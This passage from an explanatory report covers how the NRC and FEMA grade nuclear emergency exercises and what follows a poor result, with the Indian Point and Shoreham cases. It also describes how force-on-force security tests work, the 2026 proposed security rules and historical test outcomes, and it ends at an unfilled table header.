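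Minor problems rank below green. The licensee must correct them, but inspectors generally leave them out of their public reports. The 2026 overhaul moved more problems into this category. For example, a plant gets a green finding if it has no agreement with any qualified hospital or ambulance service to treat contaminated patients, but the problem is minor if an agreement has lapsed and the provider is still willing to help. King argued that the new threshold would make ranking less subjective, but acknowledged that fewer published findings could reduce outside confidence in the inspections. An NRC staff member formally dissented from the change, and the agency did not publish the objection.

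### The running score

Between inspections, the NRC follows each licensee's drill and exercise performance indicator. This is the percentage of emergency classifications, notifications and protective action recommendations that staff made on time and accurately:

**Indicator = timely and accurate actions ÷ opportunities to perform them × 100**

The indicator is green at 90 percent or above. Below that, the NRC increases its oversight of the plant. The NRC does not score dose assessment separately, because it expects errors in the assessment to show up in the recommendations.

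A notification succeeds if the governments receive at least the emergency class within the 15-minute limit. If the licensee cannot reach one of them, the critique should record the delay. The licensee is at fault if it could have prevented the delay, for instance by keeping its telephone list up to date.

Suppose a licensee's staff got 101 of 112 opportunities right in drills and six of eight right in the biennial exercise. Their total would be 107 of 120, or 89.2 percent, just below the threshold.

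Now suppose the critique catches only one of the two failures in the exercise. The licensee would report 108 successes, or exactly 90 percent, and its indicator would stay green. An inspector who had seen the other failure would challenge the score, and the NRC could also issue a white finding for the critique. If no inspector had seen that failure, the plant would avoid the extra oversight.

The example also shows that an average can hide poor performance. The staff got only 75 percent right in the exercise, but the drills supplied most of the opportunities. Good performance on one task can also hide poor performance on another. If 12 of the 120 opportunities were protective action recommendations, the staff could get half of those wrong, do everything else correctly, and score 95 percent. Inspectors can partly make up for this by looking at the individual failures when they decide what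 to watch.

According to King, every indicator that left the green band from 2015 to 2024 concerned disturbances in plant operation. A licensee's exercise score leaves the green band if it falls below 90 percent, so no score can have fallen that low in those years.

### How FEMA grades the offsite authorities

The criteria under FEMA's capability targets come with guidance on the critical tasks an evaluator needs to see. FEMA does not use the NRC's colours or running score.

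FEMA's *New Terms to Classify REPP Exercise-Related Observations and Issues* (2015) established the current categories:

- A Level 1 finding is a performance problem serious enough that it could lead to a determination that offsite preparedness does not provide reasonable assurance. FEMA previously called this a deficiency.
- A Level 2 finding is a performance problem that would not, by itself, harm public health and safety.
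- A plan issue is a fault in the written plan or procedures rather than in how people carried them out.

Evaluators can also record a "demonstrated strength" for work that deserves special recognition. After the exercise, an improvement plan addresses every finding and plan issue.

If a county sends an evacuation message to the wrong area because its staff misread a correct map, the mistake is a performance problem and could be a Level 1 finding. If the staff followed a map that was wrong, it is a plan issue. FEMA's definitions make no exception for mistakes that the county identifies itself, so a county may receive a finding for a mistake it admits, even though a licensee in the same exercise can avoid one by reporting its staff's mistake.

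Participants can correct some problems during the exercise. Under rules that FEMA adopted in 2001, a county whose main and backup communications systems both failed could avoid an adverse mark by switching to another backup. But FEMA would record a problem if the failure affected, or could have affected, the county's performance. In either case, the county had to repair the equipment by its next scheduled communications drill.

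### Grading tasks or results

Both agencies grade mainly what an observer can see, such as a declaration, a phone call or a completed form. This lets different evaluators apply the same standard to different plants and counties. However, people can learn to perform the listed steps without being able to handle an accident that those steps do not fit.

Offsite authorities made a similar complaint in the 1990s, when FEMA graded them against 33 objectives, each with a checklist of detailed "points of review". FEMA set up a committee in 1996 to review the programme and published its proposals in *Publication of Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Program Strategic Review Draft Final Recommendations* (1998). The committee concluded that the checklists left little room to meet an objective by other means. States and counties also complained that FEMA's regional offices applied the programme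 inconsistently, so even detailed checklists had not produced consistent grading, the main benefit of standard tasks.

The committee proposed merging the objectives into six broad evaluation areas. Evaluators would focus on what a county achieved and give it more freedom to choose its methods. The committee also wanted a surprise drill once every six years. A FEMA controller would start a simulated fast-moving accident, and officials would have to warn the public within 15 minutes or receive a deficiency.

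FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* (2001) adopted the six areas, and exercises had to use them from January 2002. They covered managing the response, deciding on protective actions, carrying them out, measuring radiation in the field, informing the public, and supporting evacuees and patients. FEMA received 83 comments on its draft, most of them from state and local agencies. Several commenters welcomed the change, but others still found the criteria too prescriptive. A public interest group objected that some criteria lowered standards, and FEMA denied that they did.

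The group had a reasonable case, because part of the reform replaced demonstrations with paperwork. Offsite authorities used to have to demonstrate a shift change once every six years, to prove they could staff a response around the clock. Volunteers often took time off for this and arrived when the exercise was almost over. FEMA dropped the demonstration and instead asked the authorities to certify their staffing in an annual letter, backed up by visits from its own specialists. It also stopped re-evaluating facilities that had not changed.

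FEMA worried that staff on other shifts might not be as good as the main team, so it asked whether key staff from different shifts should take turns in the evaluated exercise. Commenters overwhelmingly opposed the idea, some because of the burden on volunteers and others because they wanted FEMA to grade their primary team, and FEMA dropped it. A good result can therefore show what a county's best people can do on a planned day, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the staff on duty at night would handle an unexpected emergency.

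State and local agencies also opposed exercises at night, on weekends or on holidays. NRC staff supported off-hours and unannounced exercises, pointing out that real events happen at those times. FEMA agreed in principle that its criteria should provide for both, but postponed setting a standard until it had decided how much credit to give for real emergencies and other exercises.

Grading by results is also difficult because an exercise produces few real results. Evaluators mostly see decisions and messages, and a team can reach the right decision by luck. The way the NRC grades the licensee handles this problem better. If staff recommend the correct evacuation after entering the wrong figures in a dose calculation, the NRC counts the recommendation as a success in the running score but still expects the critique to record a weakness, since the same mistake could endanger people in a different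 accident.

FEMA has since moved partway back towards checklists. Its 2001 notice dropped the old points of review, but according to the NRC, FEMA's current manual again directs evaluators to "critical tasks and key points of review".

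## What happens after a poor emergency exercise?

After a poor exercise, the licensee and the offsite authorities correct what went wrong, and in serious cases they repeat part of the exercise. If the problems persist, FEMA can withdraw its approval of the offsite plans and the NRC can order the reactor to shut down. The rules set deadlines for most of these steps but leave the shutdown decision to the NRC's judgment.

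### Corrections and repeat exercises

Appendix E sets no deadline for correcting weaknesses identified in critiques of biennial exercises, drills or training sessions. A white finding, or a running score below 90 percent, brings an extra NRC inspection, in which inspectors check whether the licensee has understood the cause of the problem and whether the fix is likely to last.

*Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Production and Utilization Facilities* (Appendix E in the Code of Federal Regulations) requires a remedial exercise if the biennial exercise did not test the emergency plan satisfactorily and, as a result, the NRC either cannot find reasonable assurance after consulting FEMA or cannot tell whether the licensee's emergency staff have kept up their key skills. The second ground can apply even if the plan is sound.

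A remedial exercise can be much smaller than the original. State and local governments need to take part only enough to show that they have fixed what went wrong. If one county was slow to warn the public, it might repeat the warning with the licensee and the state, without the hospitals or the other counties. When the problem is offsite, FEMA's regional administrator decides who must participate. FEMA can also accept other remedies, such as a drill or a change to the written plan.

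### The deadlines offsite

FEMA's timetable comes from its own regulations and its 1993 memorandum of understanding with the NRC. The memorandum's term for a Level 1 finding is "deficiency".

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of the exercise | FEMA briefs the participants on the preliminary results. |
| Within 10 days of the exercise | FEMA officially notifies the state and the NRC of any deficiency. The NRC then formally notifies the licensee. |
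| About 60 days after notification | The NRC consults FEMA and assesses progress. |
| Within 120 days | The offsite authorities should have corrected the deficiency, if necessary through a remedial exercise. |
| Four months after FEMA makes an initial determination that the offsite plans are inadequate | FEMA withdraws its approval, unless the state has fixed the problem or submitted an acceptable plan for fixing it. |
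| Four months after the NRC finds that it lacks reasonable assurance | If the problem remains, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. |

FEMA discusses its evaluation at a public meeting near the plant, so officials from a county that performed badly have to hear about it in front of residents.

*Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness* (eCFR, 1983), a federal regulation, describes how FEMA withdraws its approval of an emergency plan. FEMA first writes to the state's governor and the NRC, detailing the problems. If the state offers an acceptable plan to correct them, the two sides negotiate a schedule, and FEMA withdraws approval only if the state misses the agreed date. FEMA must announce a withdrawal in the Federal Register and in the local newspaper with the largest daily circulation. Anyone with an interest in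 the decision then has 30 days to appeal to the head of FEMA, but only on the ground that substantial evidence did not support it. Failing to hold exercises as often as the rules require is also a ground for withdrawal.

The NRC's four-month limit is in section 50.54(s) of the eCFR. When it expires, the NRC must decide what to do, but it does not have to close the plant. It can let the reactor keep running on the same grounds that allow it to license a plant with deficient plans, such as adequate interim measures. The same limit was in the NRC's 1980 rules and is also in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules.

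These periods can follow one another. If a county fails badly and nobody fixes the problem, FEMA might allow the full 120 days before it starts to withdraw approval, then give the state four months, after which the NRC could give the licensee another four. The reactor could run for about a year after the exercise before the NRC had to decide on a shutdown, or longer if FEMA and the state had negotiated a schedule. But FEMA can begin a withdrawal at any time, and the NRC can act sooner if it thinks the danger warrants it.

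### Indian Point and the 120-day clock

After receiving a letter from FEMA dated 2 August 1982, the NRC notified a licensee that it had 120 days to correct the significant deficiencies described in the letter. The NRC gave the company 30 days to describe its plans in writing, and said it would decide whether to shut the reactor down if the deficiencies remained after 120 days. The notice almost certainly concerned Indian Point, a plant on the Hudson River north of New York City, where the NRC set a 120-day deadline that same week.

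FEMA evaluated an exercise at Indian Point in March 1982 and found serious gaps in the offsite plans. Rockland County, across the river from the plant, then withdrew from the joint planning to write its own plan. The participants held another exercise in March 1983, but FEMA still could not confirm that Rockland was prepared, or that neighbouring Westchester County would have enough bus drivers.

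In May 1983 the NRC voted to close both operating reactors on 9 June unless the situation improved. New York State then arranged for its own staff to cover for Rockland County, and in June the commissioners voted three to two to let the plant keep running. The threat of closure had led to a practical remedy, but only about 10 months after FEMA's letter, and the NRC accepted state employees in place of a county that still had no finished plan.

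### Can opponents challenge the results in court?

Before the NRC licenses a new reactor, members of the public with a stake in the decision can demand a hearing before a licensing board, a panel of the agency's administrative judges. In July 1982 the NRC changed its rules so that a board could reach its decision without considering the emergency exercise. The agency wanted to treat the exercise as part of its own final inspection of the plant. Exercises take place late in construction, and arguments about the results could hold up a reactor that was otherwise ready to run.

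The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia struck the change down. The Atomic Energy Act entitles people to a hearing on the issues that matter to a licensing decision. The court held that because the NRC relied on exercise results when deciding whether to grant a licence, it could not exclude those results from the hearing. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1985, and the NRC removed the invalidated language from its rules that May.

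The ruling did not require the NRC to hear disputes over minor problems in an exercise, such as a late phone call. The agency afterwards told its boards to hear only claims that an exercise had revealed a fundamental flaw in the emergency plan. Under the eCFR's *Emergency plans*, the board in these hearings presumes that a FEMA finding is correct unless someone produces evidence against it.

Litigation then conflicted with another rule, which required the full exercise to take place within a year before the licence was issued. If the hearing took longer than that, the exercise expired before the hearing ended. In the Federal Register (1987), the NRC extended the period to two years, noting that six plants had needed exemptions from the one-year limit in the previous two years, for periods ranging from two weeks to 11 months. Utilities also struggled to predict when their plants would be ready.

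The 18 public comments split evenly on the change. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, which opposed it, argued that emergency workers turn over fairly quickly and need a full exercise every year. The NRC replied that states and counties respond to hurricanes and chemical leaks anyway, and that their money would do more good if spent on training and equipment. It was stricter with the licensee, which hires many of its operating staff in the last 12 to 18 months before start-up. If the full exercise was more than a year old, the licensee still had to retest its onsite plan.

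The court gave opponents a right to contest the exercise, and the NRC allowed for the resulting delay by accepting older evidence. The right has also become less useful as fewer companies apply for new licences. The NRC does not need a new finding of reasonable assurance to renew an existing licence, and a biennial exercise at an operating plant does not lead to a licensing hearing.

### Shoreham

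The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, was the main example of such a delay in the NRC's 1987 notice. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had nearly finished building it when the Suffolk County legislature concluded in February 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely. The county refused to adopt or carry out any emergency plan for the plant, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO wrote its own offsite plan, in which its employees would do much of the usual work of county staff and police.

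LILCO rehearsed the plan on 13 February 1986. FEMA evaluated the exercise, and neither the county nor the state took part. In December 1987 the licensing board decided that the exercise had left out too much of the plan to meet the NRC's requirements for a full exercise. In February 1988 it found that the exercise had also revealed fundamental flaws, including poor communication about simulated accidents that blocked evacuation roads. By then the exercise was almost two years old, so even the longer period was about to run out.

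The company held another exercise in June 1988, and this time FEMA's conclusion was favourable. The NRC had also adopted the Realism Rule in November 1987. To use it, a company must show that it cannot meet the usual standards because the governments refuse to plan, that it has made a sustained, good-faith effort to win their cooperation, and that its own plan would adequately protect the public. The board may presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan in a real emergency. A county can rebut this by offering an adequate plan that it would use instead, but this would supply the government plan whose absence was blocking the licence.

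The state and the county kept fighting until the NRC dismissed them from the case for refusing to hand over evidence. In April 1989 the agency granted Shoreham a full-power licence. But LILCO had already agreed in February to sell the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, to the state for one dollar, in return for help with its finances, including higher electricity rates. The reactor had run only in low-power tests and never operated commercially. The state had it dismantled.

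The exercise did not close Shoreham. LILCO's poor performance in 1986 delayed the licence and gave opponents evidence, but the company corrected the flaws and performed better two years later. The county and the state had refused to cooperate since 1983, and they kept refusing after FEMA was satisfied. The exercise probably still affected the outcome, because each year of litigation added to the cost of a plant that earned nothing, which made a settlement more attractive. If the county had cooperated, the same weaknesses would probably have led to a remedial exercise and a licence.

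### Who pays?

The licensee pays for FEMA's work, even when FEMA is evaluating somebody else. The eCFR's *Fee for Services in Support, Review and Approval* (1991) lets FEMA charge the licensee for helping to develop the scenario, evaluating the exercise, holding meetings and writing reports. FEMA bills each site every six months and calls the licensee the "ultimate beneficiary".

A poor exercise increases what the company owes FEMA. The company pays for FEMA's part in any remedial exercise and for its review of any resulting changes to state or county plans. If a county asks FEMA for technical help to fix a problem that the exercise revealed, the company pays for that too. It also pays for FEMA's lawyers and witnesses when they defend the agency's findings in an NRC hearing.

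The rule set an hourly rate of $39 for FEMA's staff in the 1991 fiscal year and charged for contractors at cost. At that rate, a remedial exercise that took FEMA's staff 400 hours would have cost the company $15,600. FEMA has since adopted another rule, 44 CFR Part 354, which charges licensees annual fees meant to cover the full cost of its programme for nuclear plants. Neither rule requires FEMA to pay for the counties' own staff or volunteers.

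This arrangement protects the evaluators better than many others in which a company pays for its own assessment. The licensee cannot choose a more lenient evaluator, and it cannot withhold payment after a bad report, because FEMA can collect the fee as a debt to the government. But when a county performs badly, the licensee pays most of the extra federal cost, so the county has little financial reason to improve.

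### Why the threat works

Fees are small compared with the cost of a shutdown. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts around the clock produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a shutdown would cost the owner $960,000 a day in lost sales, or about $115 million over 120 days. A licensee therefore has a strong financial reason to give a struggling county radios, training or help from the plant's planners.

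The NRC has no authority over counties, but it can influence them by punishing the licensee when they perform poorly. This works when a county lacks money or expertise, because the licensee can supply both, but it works badly when the county wants the plant to close. Harsher penalties for the licensee then give the county more reason to refuse to cooperate, as Shoreham and Indian Point both showed. The NRC's discretion to accept interim measures limits an uncooperative county's power, but it also lets a plant keep running with a gap in the public's protection.

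The severity of the penalty is also a weakness. Closing a reactor removes a large source of electricity and can threaten the owner's solvency, so regulators hesitate to do it over a problem that a county might fix in a few months. At Indian Point, the commissioners set a date for closure, then let it pass without closing the plant. A licensee that expects such hesitation has less reason to fear closure, though it still faces the inspections, public criticism and legal costs that come first.

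The threat is more credible against a new plant, because the NRC does not have to take away something the company already has. Companies building new reactors often seek a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. If FEMA identifies a deficiency in the first full exercise at such a plant, section 50.54(gg) of the NRC's rules limits the reactor to 5 percent of its rated power, and allows even that only if the licensee's own preparedness is adequate. The limit ends 30 days after FEMA reports that the offsite authorities have corrected the problem, unless the NRC finds that it still lacks reasonable assurance. While the limit applies, the company loses nearly all its revenue without a vote by the commissioners, whereas an operating reactor keeps running unless they vote to shut it down.

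The licence gives the NRC this influence over offsite preparedness only where the emergency planning zone extends beyond the plant. Where the zone stops at the site boundary, the licensee must still correct its own weaknesses, but a county's poor preparation does not put the company's licence at risk. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would allow this smaller zone for more reactors.

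## How does a force-on-force security test work?

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" the equipment that keeps a reactor's fuel cool, and the plant's guards try to stop them. The NRC suspended these tests after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and resumed them in November 2004 under a redesigned programme. Through 2025, its inspectors wrote the attack scenarios. In April 2026 the agency voted to give licensees a larger part in writing them, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

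### Four weeks from plan to attack

After preparing in their offices, the inspectors spent a planning week at the plant. They toured the site and studied the protective strategy, which is the licensee's plan for stopping an attack. They checked how many guards would respond and where each would go. In tabletop drills, they simulated a series of attacks on a model of the plant and discussed what the police and other agencies would do.

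The inspectors then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, drawing on the drills, the site tour and earlier inspection reports. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units, gave the inspectors technical support, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025.

At the end of the week, the inspectors gave the scenarios to the mock adversary force, a trained team that plays the attackers, which expanded each one into a detailed mission narrative. NRC staff explain in a background paper for the commissioners that the licensee also received the narratives after the inspectors had approved them, so that it could prepare the sequence of events and the controllers' part in it. Some of the licensee's staff therefore knew the plan of attack before the guards faced it,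 and the test depended on those staff keeping it secret.

The inspectors returned two weeks later. In the meantime, the attackers rehearsed and the licensee worked out how to simulate actions that would be unsafe at a working plant, such as setting off explosives. The licensee could also challenge any part of a scenario it considered unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design-basis threat. This protected the licensee from a test that no plant could reasonably pass, but also let it argue for an easier one. From 2027 the inspectors will return after three weeks instead of two, a change the NRC made after feedback from outside the agency.

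During the exercise week, the guards normally faced two mock attacks (three until about 2014). The plant needed two guard forces, one to fight the mock attackers and the normal one to keep protecting the real plant. Both sides fired blanks, and laser equipment registered the hits. A faulty sensor could change the result by keeping a "dead" attacker in the fight. The NRC supplied the equipment through an agreement with the Department of Energy, which set the standard for testing and calibrating it. The NRC had looked into using the licensees' own equipment but found that it was not standardized enough in safety or capability.

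The inspectors watched the mock battle and then the licensee's critique of it. They also checked that the licensee had entered any weaknesses in its corrective action system. If an exercise exposed a serious gap, the licensee could cover it temporarily, such as with an extra guard post, while it worked on a permanent repair.

### Who plays the attackers?

The nuclear industry manages the mock adversary force. One team, the Composite Adversary Force, belongs to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. Entergy and NextEra, which own nuclear plants, manage the other. Since 2019 the NRC has also allowed other licensees to set up their own teams, if its staff review and approve them.

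By law, the NRC must limit conflicts of interest in force-on-force tests. The NRC staff paper lists three safeguards: an independent mock adversary force, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the agency writes with little input from the licensee.

The attacking team is separate from the guards under test, but it is not fully independent, because companies with a stake in the results run it. Attackers who wanted a plant to do well could hesitate at a fence or take the route the guards expected, and an observer might mistake that for ordinary caution. The NRC relies on its inspectors and the military advisers to make sure the team is properly prepared and to spot conflicts of interest. The attackers could still carry out a hard plan badly, but they could not choose an easy one, because the inspectors also wrote the scenario and approved the mission narrative.

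### What the attackers have to destroy

A nuclear plant has backup equipment for most of its important functions, so attackers usually can't cause a meltdown by wrecking one pump. They have to disable a target set. The NRC defines this as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage, or drain the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel, unless operators took extraordinary measures.

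Suppose that any one of three pumps can keep a reactor's core cool. The three pumps together are a target set, because attackers must destroy all of them to stop the cooling. If all three pumps draw their water through a single valve, that valve is a target set by itself, because the pumps cannot cool the core without it. The guards have to protect at least one item in every target set, because the attackers succeed if they destroy any complete set. Each exercise tests the defence of a target set that the planners have selected.

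The NRC used four outcomes through 2025. The examples below use the imaginary plant with three pumps and assume that the pumps are the selected target set.

| Outcome | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carry out the protective strategy and protect the target set. | The guards stop the attackers before they reach any pump. |
| Marginal | The guards prevent the loss of the complete target set, but the attackers simulate destroying part of it first. | The attackers "destroy" two pumps, and the guards stop them on the way to the third. |
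| Ineffective | The attackers simulate destroying or disabling the complete target set. | The attackers "destroy" all three pumps. |
| Indeterminate | Something distorts the exercise so badly that nobody can reliably determine the outcome. | A controller wrongly rules that the lead attackers are dead, and the attack collapses. |

An exercise can also be indeterminate if the guards win with tactics that the protective strategy did not anticipate or that conflict with their training. It makes sense not to count this as a success in a test, even though it would be one in a real attack, because the guards stopped the attackers by improvising rather than by following the strategy, and the guards on another shift might not improvise as well.

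"Marginal" is the least settled of the four outcomes. The staff's background paper defines only the other three, and those definitions do not make clear how inspectors should classify the loss of two pumps out of three.

An ineffective exercise counts as a performance deficiency, and the NRC assigns it a colour under separate guidance for force-on-force exercises. A licensee whose guards lose a complete target set cannot avoid a finding by admitting it afterwards. Biennial exercises are treated less strictly, because the licensee can normally avoid a finding by reporting its staff's mistakes in the critique.

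### An opponent who fights back

In a force-on-force test, mock attackers try to defeat the plant's guards and can exploit a guard who reacts slowly or leaves a door uncovered. The simulated accident in a biennial exercise, by contrast, follows a set scenario, so a pump scheduled to fail at 09:45 fails at 09:45. An approved mission narrative limits what the attackers can do, but it is hard for outsiders to know how far they may depart from it because the NRC does not publish the inspection procedure.

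Because mock attackers oppose the plant's guards, force-on-force exercises are better evidence than biennial exercises of what would happen in a real emergency. Evaluators can see whether the attackers reach the pumps. At a biennial exercise, evaluators have to infer from decisions and messages whether the public would have been safe.

The outcome alone does not show whether the guards won because they were good or because the attackers were poor. Chance also matters more than it does in a running score based on a hundred or more classifications and notifications. Guards who would lose one such attack in five would still win both exercises 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), if the exercises were independent. The next NRC-led attack would then be about three years away. Two victories are therefore weak evidence that a plant's defences are reliable, although a single defeat can reveal a weakness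 that the licensee needs to fix.

NRC staff write that force-on-force exercises still uncover weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in security plans or other documents, even at plants that have been tested several times before.

### Attacks that the test leaves out

The mock attackers cannot be stronger than the design-basis threat, which covers the adversary's equipment and tactics and focuses on attackers who do not work for a foreign state. When guards win, they show that they can beat this adversary, but a larger or better equipped group might still get through.

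After 2001 the NRC raised the number of attackers it assumed. But Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that it never required plants to defend themselves against jets or drones. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which won the 1984 court case over emergency exercises. He cites the official inquiry's finding that the al Qaeda plotters considered targeting a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they wrongly expected the airspace around it to be protected.

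The NRC has to limit the attacks a plant must be able to defeat, since no company can hire enough guards to defeat every conceivable one. Lyman accepts that there is no practical way to protect a plant from a hijacked airliner. That argument is weaker for small drones, which are cheap and easy to buy. In either case, the government has to deal with any attack beyond the limit, and a force-on-force exercise provides no evidence about how well it would do so.

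The limit also affects how often plants win. With the same guards, plants would lose more often if the NRC assumed twice as many attackers, and less often if it assumed fewer. A long run of good results is therefore reassuring only if the NRC has updated the assumed adversary to match the real one.

### The cost of secrecy

Local residents can hear FEMA discuss a biennial exercise in public, but they learn very little about a force-on-force exercise. The NRC publishes national totals for each outcome every year and puts the details in a separate, nonpublic enclosure. Its public summary of each plant's performance shows whether a security finding is green or worse. If a finding is worse than green, the NRC does not release the details or say whether it is white, yellow or red.

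The NRC withholds details from the public because an account of how the mock attackers reached the pumps could help someone plan a real attack. Congress receives more information. The NRC must report the results of every evaluation, and any corrective action, to one Senate committee and one House committee in both classified and unclassified form.

The secrecy leaves outsiders with few ways to hold the licensee or the NRC to account. Residents cannot press the company to improve if they do not know that their plant's guards lost. Researchers cannot find out whether the same plants lose repeatedly, or whether inspectors are too willing to call a defeat indeterminate. The secrecy also makes the industry's role in running the attacking team harder to accept, because outsiders cannot judge whether the attackers tried hard enough.

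The case for secrecy is strong until the licensee has fixed the weakness, and weaker afterwards. The NRC could wait a few years and then name the plants that lost, without describing the attacks. The industry would probably resist. Publicity can create pressure to end the tests as well as to improve security. Lyman writes that companies found the results of the 1990s tests embarrassing and pushed the NRC to end the programme, which it did in the summer of 1998, though the tests later resumed.

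### The June 2026 proposal

On 23 June 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite many of its security rules. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) describes the 253-page document as an "omnibus" overhaul, covering subjects from random drug testing to spent fuel storage. The most important change for force-on-force exercises would redefine what the guards must prevent.

Plants must now prevent significant core damage and the sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent any release of radioactive material that would give a person a dose above 25 rem (250 millisieverts) (NRC 2026, Federal Register). This limit applies over any two hours at the edge of the area the licensee controls, and over the whole release at the edge of a wider zone. The NRC already uses these doses to assess the design and location of reactors.

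The accident at Three Mile Island melted part of the core but released little radiation. If attackers caused the same damage today, the plant would fail to meet its security objective under the current standard but would meet it under the proposed one, because doses outside the plant would be far below the limit.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the new standard would tolerate attacks that released more radiation than the 1979 accident. Lyman, speaking for the group, called this "the height of irresponsibility" and said the rule's purpose was to save reactor owners money.

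The NRC argues that the present standard does not suit every new design, since some reactors may not have a conventional core. A limit on releases could apply to any reactor, and it concerns the harm the public would actually suffer. In the NRC's announcement (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the rule would focus on credible risks "without compromising security". The agency also says existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, so none would have to change anything.

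The objection still stands despite that last argument, because existing plants could also choose to change. A licensee that adopted the new objective would identify its "achievable target sets". These would include only equipment that the design-basis attackers could destroy and whose loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the limit. They would exclude damage that staff could remedy after the guards regained control and before such a release.

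In the example with three pumps, the licensee might show that its operators could restore cooling in time another way. The pumps would then no longer be an achievable target set, and attackers who destroyed all three might not have won. The plant's test results could therefore improve even if its guards were no better. Much would depend on whether operators could really do the repair work just after a gun battle at the plant. Their ability to do so would rest on the emergency skills tested in the biennial exercise as much as on the guards.

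The change is better justified for small reactors that can cool themselves. If a licensee could show that its plant had no achievable target sets, even without help from operators or guards, the NRC would exempt it from most of the main physical security rule. Such a plant might never face a mock attack, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC decide which facilities to test, and the three-year interval set by Congress applies only to those facilities.

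The proposal would also change how all plants may staff and train their guard forces:

- The NRC would drop the minimum of 10 armed responders at each plant and let the licensee work out how many it needs.
- Licensees could rely partly or entirely on the police or other armed responders from outside. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers local police a poor substitute, because they have other duties, might arrive late and lack the training. A licensee that wanted to rely on outside responders alone would first need the commissioners' approval, which is a significant safeguard that the group's statement does not mention.
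- Guards would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. Licensees would still run at least one full force-on-force exercise of their own every year, but each guard would have to take part only once every three years instead of annually.

The NRC justifies the cut in training by saying that licensees have mature programmes and that their guards have consistently kept up their skills. It estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. Nearly all of this would go to the industry. The figures support Lyman's claim that the proposal would save owners money, but they do not show that plants would be less safe, since some of the rules may add cost without adding protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection against the theft of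 some more highly enriched fuels that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

The comment period closed on 27 July 2026. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November as the date for the final rule. By September, the agency had moved the date to 12 January 2027, according to a schedule compiled by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The rule was still not final in late October, judging by gHale's report that month on the agency's rule changes. Until a final rule takes effect, a plant's guards must still prevent core damage, even if no radiation would escape.

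## What do the results say about readiness?

Guards at US nuclear sites now stop mock attackers in about nine exercises out of ten. In the 1990s, the attackers won at between a third and a half of the plants. Security has probably improved a great deal since then, but the results are weak evidence about any single plant. The evidence on accident response is even weaker, because no real accident has tested it.

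### How often did the attackers win before 2001?

By 1998 mock attackers had reportedly succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, a failure rate of 47 percent. Lyman still cites this figure. NRC chairman Shirley Ann Jackson made a weaker claim in the official source, a letter of 3 May 1999 to Congressman Edward Markey. She wrote that evaluation teams had identified weaknesses at 27 plants, and that some of these weaknesses were failures to keep the attackers away from vital equipment.

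David Orrik, the security specialist who led the teams, was more specific two days later at a public meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999). He counted the times the attackers had realistically reached and "sabotaged" a critical target set, which came to about 40 at the 27 plants. His section chief, Richard Rosano, who had read the same reports, put significant vulnerabilities at only 6 or 7 percent.

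They disagreed mainly about what counts as significant. The evaluators stopped each exercise when the attackers reached their target, and nobody worked out whether the reactor's operators could still have saved the core. Orrik accepted that operators could probably have prevented a large release in some cases, but said that a release was inevitable in others. The 47 percent figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the guards lost, but it overstates how often a real attack would have caused a meltdown.

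Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), later reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations held from 1991 to 2001. The figures in GAO (2003) add up to 29 evaluations, or 36 percent, in which the guards lost at least one exercise. This is hard to reconcile with Orrik's count. If both counts defined a loss the same way, the guards lost in only about two of the last 23 evaluations, which would be a very sudden improvement. The NRC complained that GAO's draft was not "appropriately balanced", but the counts came from the NRC's own reports.

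Licensees had up to 12 months' notice of these tests, and many used it to strengthen their defences. GAO found that guards lost at 10 of the 45 plants (22 percent) that had added guards, barriers or training, and at 19 of the 35 (54 percent) that had not. Licensees chose whether to prepare, so other differences between the plants may explain part of the gap.

The reports also understated the preparation. They mentioned extra guards in 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the security plan called for, by an average of 80 percent. Some of the 35 "unprepared" plants probably had extra guards too, so their everyday defences may have been even weaker than the 54 percent suggests.

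The NRC issued no violations for these defeats, because the plants were following their approved security plans. Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach reviewed a complaint by NRC security staff in 1998 and concluded, in *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*, that most plants complied with their plans but could not necessarily show that they could repel the design-basis threat. One of the complainants added that some licensees had dropped their extra measures after the test.

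### The record since 2018

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium. These included 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Three more exercises were cancelled, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in federal funding.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
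|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
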